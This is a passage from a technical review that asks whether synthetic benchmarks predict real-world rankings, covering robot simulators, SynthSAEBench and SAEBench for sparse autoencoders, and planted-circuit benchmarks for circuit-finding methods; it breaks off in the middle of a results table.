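*RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena for eight policies. Its simulator is a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will see next. The correlation rose with the number of trials, as the attenuation formula predicts, although more trials also brought more varied tasks and scenes.

*A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement. It compared the rankings of nine policies on the simulated and real parts of the *RoboDojo* (2026) benchmark, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.58 depending on the metric. The paper's published scores show that success rate had the highest correlation and the furthest point a policy reached in a task had the lowest.

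The simulator may not be the only reason the rankings differ. RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, and the researchers could match only six between the two sets, so the rankings partly reflect different tasks. The real tasks were also so hard that eight of the nine policies succeeded less than 5% of the time. Judging by the percentages, most policies probably had about 170 attempts, in which case third and fourth place were only two successes apart.

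The remaining policy, π0.5, came first in both parts and accounts for most of the apparent agreement on success rates. The Pearson correlation is 0.71 with π0.5 and 0.19 without it. MMRV would not reveal this dependence on one policy, because the other eight have such similar real success rates that MMRV would be at most about 0.04 however they were reordered.

#### What each point stands for

A high correlation does not always mean that a simulator can identify the better method. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 across 22 combinations of robot and task. But the study used versions of a single policy, fine-tuned for each task, so the result shows that simulation can predict which tasks will be difficult, but not whether it can predict which policy will perform better.

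Other studies mix the two questions. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *H2RBench*, calculated a correlation of 0.89 from 16 points, one for each combination of four training methods and four tasks. *WorldComposer* (2026) similarly combines four policies and three tasks to reach 0.91. A small example shows how this can mislead:

| Task | Method | Simulation | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 90% | 80% |
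| Easy | B | 80% | 90% |
| Hard | A | 20% | 10% |
| Hard | B | 10% | 20% |

The simulator gives the worse method a higher score on both tasks, yet the correlation across the four points is 0.96. Calculating the correlation separately for each task would reveal the error. A test of auditing tools that combined obvious and well-hidden behaviours could have the same problem, since nearly every tool would do better on the obvious ones.

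How well a simulation scores also depends on how much the tested methods differ in quality. Li and colleagues tested SIMPLER, their set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups. On one set-up, they obtained an average correlation of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056 for six policies. Three of the six were the same policy saved at different stages of training, including the start. Telling an untrained policy from a finished one is much easier than choosing between two good ones, which is the decision developers usually face.

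*DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, and an MMRV of zero on both, but it tested only three kinds of policy. A random ordering of three policies is correct one time in six, and Fisher's formula can't give a confidence interval for a correlation based on three points, because n − 3 is zero. In all but one case, simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success, so the simulator would have predicted the scores poorly even though it ranked the policies correctly.

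#### Who ran the comparison

Every overall correlation of 0.89 or more in these studies comes from a team testing a simulator it built. Such teams choose the tasks and can adjust the simulator before they publish, though that does not make the results wrong. Xiao and colleagues, for example, adjusted friction for some objects to make the simulation match reality more closely. Yang and colleagues report that adjusting their simulated robots and objects raised the correlation from 0.952 to 0.967 across 14 combinations of robot and task.

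*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators by testing five recent policies on nine tabletop tasks while changing the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects. SIMPLER's average correlation with reality was 0.40, far below the figure its developers had reported. The other two, VLA-Arena and REALM, averaged 0.73 and 0.79.

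This experiment used a different robot, different policies and many different tasks from the original SIMPLER experiment, and all five policies were finished products. The researchers ran only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change, so attenuation probably lowered all three averages. The ranking of the simulators is also uncertain, because with only five policies, a single correlation of 0.79 would have an interval from about −0.3 to almost 1. Still, a correlation measured with one robot and one group of policies is clearly not a fixed property of a simulator.

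#### Which tasks and which flaws

Liu and colleagues found that the gap between simulation and reality was smaller for tasks that tolerate some imprecision, such as stacking bowls, and much larger for hanging up mugs and inserting tubes, which require precise alignment or complicated contact. SIMPLER's tasks involve mostly rigid objects, because physics engines can simulate these reasonably well. An average over tasks chosen because they are easy to simulate may therefore hide the tasks on which a simulator fails.

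Making a simulator more realistic can also make it less predictive if the improvement is incomplete. Li and colleagues tested three policies on opening and closing drawers while they varied the appearance of the scene. With no visual corrections, MMRV was 0.087. Adding a photograph of the real background and a more realistic drawer raised it to 0.142. It fell to 0.050 only when they also corrected the robot's appearance. They suspect that the policies reacted badly to scenes whose parts did not match. These figures could easily change with so few policies, but they show why predictivity is worth measuring again after each improvement.

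Another useful check is whether policies have the same weaknesses in simulation and in reality. In the comparison of three simulators, unfamiliar objects lowered performance the most on the real robot, and changes in appearance usually lowered it the least. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in SIMPLER changes in appearance tended to lower performance more than changes in the wording of the instruction. Li and colleagues used SIMPLER to predict a weakness before testing for it on a real robot. In SIMPLER, a policy called Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the colour and texture of the robot's arm. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again fell more than that of another policy, RT-1-X. A successful prediction is more convincing than a correlation that the developers could have improved by tuning.

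#### Methods that have adapted to the simulator

Kadian and colleagues trained their navigation models in Habitat, so the models could learn to exploit its flaws. Most of the policies in the later studies learned from real robots and couldn't do this, which may help explain why those studies found higher correlations.

A little training in the simulator can make the comparison fairer, since a policy may otherwise fail only because the images look unfamiliar. *A Practical Recipe* fine-tuned its five policies on a small number of demonstrations in REALM, and the average correlation between simulated and real scores rose from 0.79 to 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies' weaknesses in simulation matched their real weaknesses less well than without any fine-tuning, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

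An interpretability researcher runs the same risk when they keep adjusting an SAE design until it scores well on a synthetic benchmark. Even if the benchmark predicted how well earlier designs worked on real models, it may not do so for the new one, because the earlier designs weren't tuned on it.

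## Testing sparse autoencoders on generated activations

Repeating the robotics comparison with SAEs would require two scores for each SAE design, one on synthetic activations and one on a real language model. SynthSAEBench provides exact scores on synthetic activations. For real models, most researchers use *SAEBench*, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025. It is a suite of eight indirect measures that stand in for ground truth, and recent work has cast doubt on several of them.

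### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first fix a dictionary of 16,384 feature directions, each a random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions. They push the directions slightly apart with 100 steps of gradient descent, after which the cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model as wide as Gemma-2-2B.

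The dictionary stays the same for every sample. To produce one activation, the generator goes through five steps:

1. It draws a number gᵢ for each feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The numbers for different features are correlated.
2. It makes feature i fire if gᵢ exceeds the threshold Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chosen firing probability and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The most common feature has a probability of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.25. The rarest has a probability of 0.0005 and a threshold of 3.29.
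3. It gives each firing feature a strength, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean lies between 4 and 5.
4. It applies the hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The generator switches off any feature whose parent is not firing, and if several siblings fire, it keeps one at random. It also scales each child by its parent's strength. If "golden retriever" has a strength of 4.5, and "dog" fires at 6 when its average is 5, the child's strength becomes 4.5 × 6/5 = 5.4.
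5. It multiplies each direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a small constant offset.

About 34 features fire in a typical sample. A child feature that can fire only with its parent would otherwise fire too rarely, so the generator raises its starting probability. For example, if a feature should appear in 1% of samples and its parent appears in 10%, the generator starts it at about 10%, then corrects further for competition between siblings.

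The correlations in the first step are weak. They come from 25 shared factors, each with a typical weight of 0.1, so the correlation between two features' numbers is usually about √25 × 0.1² = 0.05. Most of the dependence between features therefore comes from the hierarchy.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because a real model presumably has more features than any SAE has latents. Training one on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

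### Scoring directions and firing

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well an SAE's dictionary directions match the true ones. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible. MCC is the average similarity of the pairs:

MCC = (1/L) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

Here L is the number of latents, wⱼ is the direction of latent j, and dᵢ is the direction of the feature paired with it. If every latent points exactly along its feature, MCC is 1. Random directions would score about 0.15, because with so many features, one usually lies fairly close to any given direction.

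F1 measures whether the latents fire at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature that its direction matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is really present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fires, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature is present in 100 samples and its latent fires in 120, 90 of them correctly, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

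### The main results

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs, varied the average number of active latents from 15 to 45, and repeated each setting with five random seeds. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, and the best MCC, although they reconstructed activations poorly. They are trained to reconstruct the activation from their first 128 latents alone, then from the first 512, 2,048 and all 4,096, which encourages them to put general features first.

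Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1 scores. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the SAEs explained even more variance, but their MCC and F1 scores fell. They seem to exploit chance overlaps between directions, which improves reconstruction without revealing any features.

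For comparison, the team trained a supervised probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, well above the best SAE. Some gap is unsurprising, because the probes were trained on 1.6 million labelled activations, while the SAEs had no labels. But the probes are linear, which means a simple readout can detect nearly all of these features despite their overlaps. The SAEs' errors must therefore come from their design or training.

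SAEs also underperform supervised methods on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a study in which probes built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data was scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test data differed from the training data. A Google DeepMind team found a similar shortfall on a safety-related task. Someone who knows which property to look for and has labelled examples should probably train a probe. An SAE's potential advantage is finding properties nobody thought to label, which comparisons with probes don't test.

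### Agreement with known results

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five findings from real models that reappear on their benchmark. They conclude that performance on it "transfers to results on real LLM SAEs".

| Finding on real models | Result on SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction | Best F1 and MCC, low explained variance |
| Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do badly on SAEBench | Highest explained variance, poor F1 and MCC |
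| SAE latents detect concepts less well than supervised probes | Best F1 of about 0.88, against 0.974 |
| With more active latents, recall rises and precision falls | The same trade-off |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform about equally well | Nearly identical F1 with 20 or 25 active latents |

The researchers knew all five findings before they built the benchmark, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. They included hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had shown that both cause trouble for SAEs. They also tuned the training of JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents fire only above a learned threshold, to suit the synthetic data. They gave Matryoshka SAEs a new training loss that improved their scores, especially when few latents were active. These choices were sensible, but each made the expected pattern more likely to appear.

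Some of the findings would reappear on almost any benchmark. Detectors trained on labels nearly always beat detectors trained without them, and latents that fire more often usually catch more true cases and raise more false alarms. Because a bad benchmark would also reproduce these findings, they add little evidence that this one is good, by the odds formula given earlier. The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs are more informative, because a bad benchmark could easily have ranked them differently.

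Another team's results on SynthSAEBench did rank Matryoshka SAEs differently. Korznikov and colleagues tested the four designs from their own synthetic experiment on it, and measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones:

| Design, with 20 active latents | Explained variance | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
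| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Here Matryoshka SAEs came last on both measures, and the designs that reconstructed better also recovered features better. The two studies used different training settings and slightly different similarity scores, and it isn't clear which difference explains why Matryoshka SAEs ranked first in one and last in the other. Because the ranking changed between studies, there isn't yet good reason to expect it to hold on a frontier model.

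Of the four kinds of transfer claim, the five findings best support the claim that failures carry over. On both synthetic and real activations, SAEs can reconstruct well and still have poor latents. The findings can't show whether scores carry over, because nobody can calculate F1 against Gemma's true features. They give some support to the claim that rankings carry over, though Korznikov and colleagues' results weaken it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't report a correlation between synthetic and real scores across their designs, and five designs would be too few to estimate one well.

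Unlike the five findings, the explanation for the Matching Pursuit result leads to a new prediction. If Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit overlaps between features, their advantage in reconstruction should be larger in narrow language models than in wide ones. Researchers could test this, although models of different widths also differ in other ways.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real features also depend on each other in more complicated ways than family trees and a few shared factors can capture. They could match the average length of their activations to a layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model, because length is easy to measure. But nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how crowded they are, so the researchers had to guess these properties, which probably matter most to an SAE. Their main pattern held when they varied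 several of the guesses.

### An attempt to improve real SAEs

Chanin's *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) describes the closest thing to a forward test. Chanin asked Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the scores on SynthSAEBench and left it running in a loop. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and reported the result. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

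MCC may have little room left to rise. Chanin also trained a set of 4,096 directions using the exact firings of the true features, and it reached an MCC of only about 0.87. With too few latents to cover every feature, training for good reconstruction apparently pulls the directions away from the true ones. F1 can go higher than the supervised probes' score, since another researcher reported 0.989 with a method that switches off any active latent that isn't needed for the reconstruction.

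One of Claude's changes adapted LISTA, an algorithm from a 2010 paper. A normal SAE encoder selects the active latents in a single pass. The modified encoder then compares the resulting reconstruction with the original activation and uses the difference to correct its first selection. This helped on SynthSAEBench, but Chanin reports that on language models it "seems to break" with a correction strength of 0.3. With weaker corrections, he could not distinguish any effect from noise.

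Chanin suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to one synthetic model. But the results are also compatible with a real improvement that SAEBench is too noisy to detect. SAEBench's measures often conflicted, and a proper test of one change could cost more than $1,000 in computing.

### How reliable are the scores on real models?

In a later audit of six SAEBench measures, Chanin tested how noisy they are by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE had about 65,000 latents and was trained on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

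| Measure | What it tests | Average score | Variation between seeds | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (5 latents) | Whether a few latents can detect a labelled concept, using 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| sae-probes (5 latents) | The same, using 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a written description of a latent predicts when it fires | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
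| RAVEL (disentanglement) | Whether editing latents changes one fact about something and leaves its other facts alone | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, SCR (10 latents) | Whether removing latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, TPP (50 latents) | Whether removing latents damages the classifier for one category and spares the others | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

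The variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. The last column is how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must be for a researcher to be 95% confident that the SAEs differ. This gap is 2.78 × √2 times the standard deviation, where 2.78 accounts for having only five runs. For TPP, the gap is almost as large as the average score.

#### Scores during training

A measure with low noise can still be invalid, so Chanin also tracked scores while four SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens. TPP fell during training for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were removed. SCR fell for two of them at its standard setting of ten latents. If these scores were valid, they would mean that the SAEs got worse during training.

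That conclusion is implausible, but a falling score doesn't by itself prove that the measure is wrong. Training certainly improves reconstruction, but the Matching Pursuit results show that reconstruction can improve while feature quality declines.

To test whether the measures can separate similar designs, Chanin trained a second set of SAEs, consisting of four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each, and calculated 34 scores. Only seven scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On SCR with ten latents, a different variant scored best for each seed. The scores agreed moderately on very different SAEs (average rank correlation 0.44) but hardly at all on the similar variants (0.08). Both correlations come from rankings of only four SAEs. Still, most proposed improvements to SAEs are small changes of this kind, and comparisons based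 on a single run will often favor the wrong one.

#### Comparison with known features

Chanin then built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR and applied them to 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. The other measures need real text or a real language model. Chanin calculated the rank correlation between each measure's scores and the true MCC, using 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing and 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

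| Measure | Few latents | More latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features the SAE should not contain | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best. The third row is a control that uses rare features, which an SAE with 4,096 latents has no room for. Scores on these features should be unrelated to SAE quality, yet TPP tracked MCC better on them than on the features it was meant to test. SCR had a fairly high correlation at its standard setting, but when many latents were removed, better SAEs tended to score lower.

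These correlations need some caution because the 35 SAEs are five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and MCC tends to rise or level off as more latents are active. A measure could therefore correlate with MCC partly because it responds to the number of active latents, without distinguishing good designs from bad ones. Chanin also uses a lenient standard, counting a measure as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1. Sparse probing tracks F1 less well than MCC, and with 16 latents its correlation for single features is −0.22.

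SCR's clearest failure doesn't depend on correlations. Chanin constructed an SAE whose directions and firings exactly matched those of the 4,096 most common features, so its MCC and F1 were both 1. At the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than this one on SCR. Defending SCR on the grounds that real activations are different would require explaining why it should work better on data where nobody can check it.

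Sparse probing has a different weakness. When probes used 16 latents, they detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99 for nearly every trained SAE, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The measure could therefore barely distinguish a mediocre SAE from a good one. Scores on Gemma are much lower (0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five), so bunching near the maximum may be less of a problem on real models.

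Sparse probing scores also don't depend on the dictionary directions. When Chanin shuffled the directions of an SAE for Gemma, so that every latent had the wrong one, the sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the sae-probes and automated interpretation scores didn't change. These measures depend only on when latents fire, so they are useless for checking directions that someone plans to use for steering. Shuffling did lower the RAVEL score, from 0.697 to 0.290.

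### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

Korznikov and colleagues approached the same problem by asking how well SAEs score on real models if training can't fully shape them. As described earlier, some of their partly random SAEs nearly matched trained ones. They used three kinds. One had fixed random directions, one had a fixed random encoder, and in the third each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B are less uniform than the headline comparison suggests:

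| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions that stay near random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Different baselines nearly matched the trained SAE on probing and on editing, and no single baseline matched it on everything. The team drew the fixed directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions were not completely random.

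The baseline that did best overall is less random than it sounds. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction starts at nearly a right angle to any given feature. If training can move it until its cosine similarity to the starting point falls to 0.8, it can reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with that feature. Without training, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such an SAE has virtually no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but it can still learn a rough version of many features.

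Results under a stricter limit support this reading. When each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, it could still reach a similarity of 0.31 with a feature, and causal editing scored 0.68. When the directions could not move at all, causal editing scored about 0.56. A modest amount of learning may therefore account for much of the SAE's success at editing.

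Across two models, two SAE designs and three seeds, trained SAEs scored significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of 60 comparisons of probing and editing. The margins were often small, however. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure. This gap is a better guide than the raw score, although a larger gap doesn't prove that the latents are the features the model uses.

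They also tested TopK, which recovered by far the most features in their synthetic experiments. On Gemma, partly random TopK SAEs again came close to the trained one, and the team concludes that TopK's synthetic advantage was an artefact of the simplified data. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because measures that barely separate trained SAEs from partly random ones could also miss a real advantage in feature recovery. It is still unknown whether TopK's lead carries over.

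### Each benchmark vouches for the other

The main evidence that SynthSAEBench results carry over to real models is that Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs behave similarly on it and on SAEBench. But confidence in particular SAEBench measures now rests partly on SynthSAEBench, because only synthetic data allows a comparison with known features. The two benchmarks could give similar results even if both measured something unrelated to the features of real models. Chanin is also an author of both, so they are not independent checks.

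The audit may even weaken the original argument for transfer. To the extent that Matryoshka SAEs earned their reputation on SCR and TPP, that reputation depends on measures that Chanin now advises researchers not to use. Noise would also make any true correlation between synthetic and real scores look weaker than it is.

Some of the evidence avoids this circularity. Rescoring the same SAE, shuffling its directions and comparing it with partly random SAEs all use real models and require no assumptions about their features. These tests can expose a bad measure, but passing them doesn't show that a measure is right. Chanin says the measures that passed the audit could still have biases that nobody can detect without ground truth on a language model.

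#### Board games as an independent check

Older work partly avoids this problem. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs on small transformers trained to predict moves in chess and Othello. The transformers were given only lists of moves, yet linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from their activations. The transformers had learned their own internal features, as language models do, and the researchers could work out what was on every square from the moves and the rules of the game.

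They scored the SAEs on coverage and reconstruction. For coverage, they took each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", found the latent that detected it best, and averaged these latents' F1 scores. For reconstruction, they selected latents that indicated a fact with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games, then used them to rebuild the board in 1,000 others. The table shows the best results for each method.

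| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on a trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

As on SynthSAEBench, supervised probes did better than SAEs. The SAEs scored low on untrained networks, which shows that they were detecting something the networks had learned. Korznikov and colleagues used a different control, making the SAE partly random and leaving the language model intact. SAEs with 8,192 latents had better board-game scores than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures, reconstruction and sparsity.

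The ground truth is less complete than with generated activations, because researchers know where the knight is but not whether the network has a separate feature for it. A coverage of 0.48 could mean that the SAE missed many features, or that the network represents common arrangements of several pieces together. The relatively high reconstruction scores fit the second explanation, since a latent for an arrangement can help rebuild the board without being a good detector for any one piece.

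Board game models can also have much less sparse features than language models, which matters because SAEs rely on only a few features being active at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined an Othello network with 128 dimensions and found that in some late layers, the average number of active features was close to 128. The paper warns that conclusions from tasks too different from language may not transfer.

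Even so, researchers could use these networks to test SynthSAEBench. They could train the same SAE designs on both and check whether F1 on generated activations predicts coverage of the chessboard. The published results don't allow this comparison, because the standard SAE is the only design that appears in both studies.

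## Testing circuit-finding methods on planted circuits

One team has scored the same circuit-finding methods on a network with a planted circuit and on four real language models, a comparison that SAE research lacks. This makes it possible to calculate how well the methods' ranking on the planted network predicts their ranking on real models, although the two kinds of score don't measure quite the same thing.

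### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents the compiler mentioned earlier, which turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. Some operations change the value at each token separately, as a multilayer perceptron (MLP) does, while others combine values from several tokens, as an attention head does.

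One short program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Given the input "xacx", it works in two steps:

1. It marks each token as "x" or not, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. It averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr converts the program into a graph, works out which values each variable can take, and translates each operation into a block of weights. It then assigns the blocks to layers and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. The compiled network has 14 dimensions, of which 12 encode the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fractions. The first MLP writes the marks and the second attention layer averages them. The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing, and are there only because a transformer alternates between attention layers and MLPs. A circuit-finding method should therefore return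 only the first MLP and the second attention layer.

Trained networks look very different from Tracr networks. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. A method might do well on such a network just by picking out the parts that aren't zero. Lindner and colleagues compressed some of their networks into fewer dimensions, which made the less important features overlap, but components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

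### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of them taken from Tracr programs. They started from interchange intervention training (IIT), in which the researcher chooses a network component to carry out each step of the program. The researcher then replaces a component's activation with its value on another input, as in the intervention described earlier, makes the same replacement at the matching step of the program, and trains the network to give the same answer as the program.

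IIT never intervenes on components outside the planted circuit, so those components can still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and component A is supposed to hold 3x. The network also contains B, which holds x, and C, which holds −x, and it outputs A + B + C + 2. B and C cancel out, so the network is correct for every x. It also passes the IIT test. For example, if x is 1 and A takes its value from x = 4, the program and the network both output 12 + 2 = 14. But if only B takes its value from x = 4, the network outputs 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 instead of 5. B affects the output although it is officially outside the circuit, so a method that reported B would be wrongly penalized.

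Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) penalizes this by also replacing activations outside the circuit and training the network to keep giving the correct answer, which is 5 in the example. In the 16 main networks, replacing a component outside the circuit in this way almost never changed the output, though the worst component changed it 9% of the time.

Other interventions give weaker evidence that the planted circuit is correct. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead, the typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers in one network. They concede that this may mean the circuits "are not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. They also replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value at once. The network for the "x" program then gave no answers within 0.05 of the original ones, although 84%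 were within 0.25. Even the correct circuit can therefore score badly on this kind of test, which researchers usually use to judge circuits in real models.

### Realism and rankings on InterpBench

To show that SIIT networks are more realistic than Tracr's, Gupta and colleagues compared both with networks trained normally on the same tasks. They measured the KL divergence between each network's weight distribution and that of the normally trained network, which is zero if the distributions are identical. They also ran ACDC, a circuit-finding method, on the networks at different thresholds, replaced everything it rejected with averages, and recorded the accuracy. They then correlated the SIIT and Tracr networks' accuracies with those of the normally trained networks.

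| Network | KL divergence from ordinary weights (one task) | Correlation with ordinary accuracies (average of five tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The correlation is the more informative of the two measures, because shuffling all the weights in a matrix would ruin the network without changing the distribution of the weights. IIT networks look slightly more realistic than SIIT networks on both measures, even though the circuits planted with IIT are less reliable. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. The ordinary networks are also tiny and perform a single task each, so a network that resembles them may not resemble a language model.

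The team then tested five methods on the 16 main networks. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose replacement barely changes the answer. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off, and an edgewise version does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing every connection at once. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several points between the two inputs.

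ACDC did significantly better than every method except EAP-IG, but its lead varied greatly. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen EAP score 91% of the time, but higher than a randomly chosen edgewise probing score only 54% of the time. Earlier comparisons, based mostly on circuits that researchers worked out by hand, found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. Gupta and colleagues trust their result more because circuits worked out by hand can be wrong. When GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John, for example, some components outside the accepted circuit affect the answer more than some inside it.

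But the planted networks may be an unfair test of some methods. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these networks, possibly because they had trained each one until it passed every intervention test. This would handicap methods that rely on gradients, such as plain EAP, and language models may not have this problem.

More recent results show smaller differences between methods. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, counted the connections that each method missed or wrongly included in 17 InterpBench networks. EAP averaged 3.61 errors and EAP-IG 2.98, and about three-quarters of the errors for each were missed connections. Their own method, which uses regression instead of interventions, averaged 3.16 and matched EAP-IG exactly on 11 of the 16 networks based on programs. A benchmark on which different methods tie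 so often is not much help in choosing between them.

Some methods now learn from planted circuits. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 25 networks with known circuits and tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a connection inside the circuit higher than one outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method trained this way could learn to rely on side effects of SIIT, such as components whose contribution hardly varies. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to planted networks and recommend testing on real models next.

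### Comparing a planted network with four real models

The paired scores come from *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). They tested circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). They also trained a six-layer InterpBench-style network to do the Mary-and-John task, which researchers call indirect object identification.

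Because nobody knows the true circuits in the real models, the team scored faithfulness, or how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the circuit is left intact:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the correct answer than the answer for a contrasting prompt. N is the full model, C is the model with all activations outside the circuit replaced by those from the contrasting prompt, and ∅ is the model with all activations replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 with all activations replaced and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

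The circuit-model distance (CMD) averages the distance between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of different sizes:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Cₖ is a circuit containing a share k of the model's connections. A CMD of 0 is best. For the planted network, the team reported AUROC instead, because its correct connections were known.

The table gives the results for indirect object identification, ordered by score on the planted network. The words after "EAP" show whether an activation is replaced by its average, a learned value, or its value on the contrasting prompt. EAP-IG has two versions, one that interpolates between activations and one that interpolates between inputs. Node attribution patching (NAP) scores components instead of connections. Uniform gradient sampling learns which connections to keep, and information flow routes compares vectors without intervening. Exact patching replaces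 one connection at a time and measures the true effect.

| Method | Planted network (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen (CMD) | Gemma (CMD) | Llama (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
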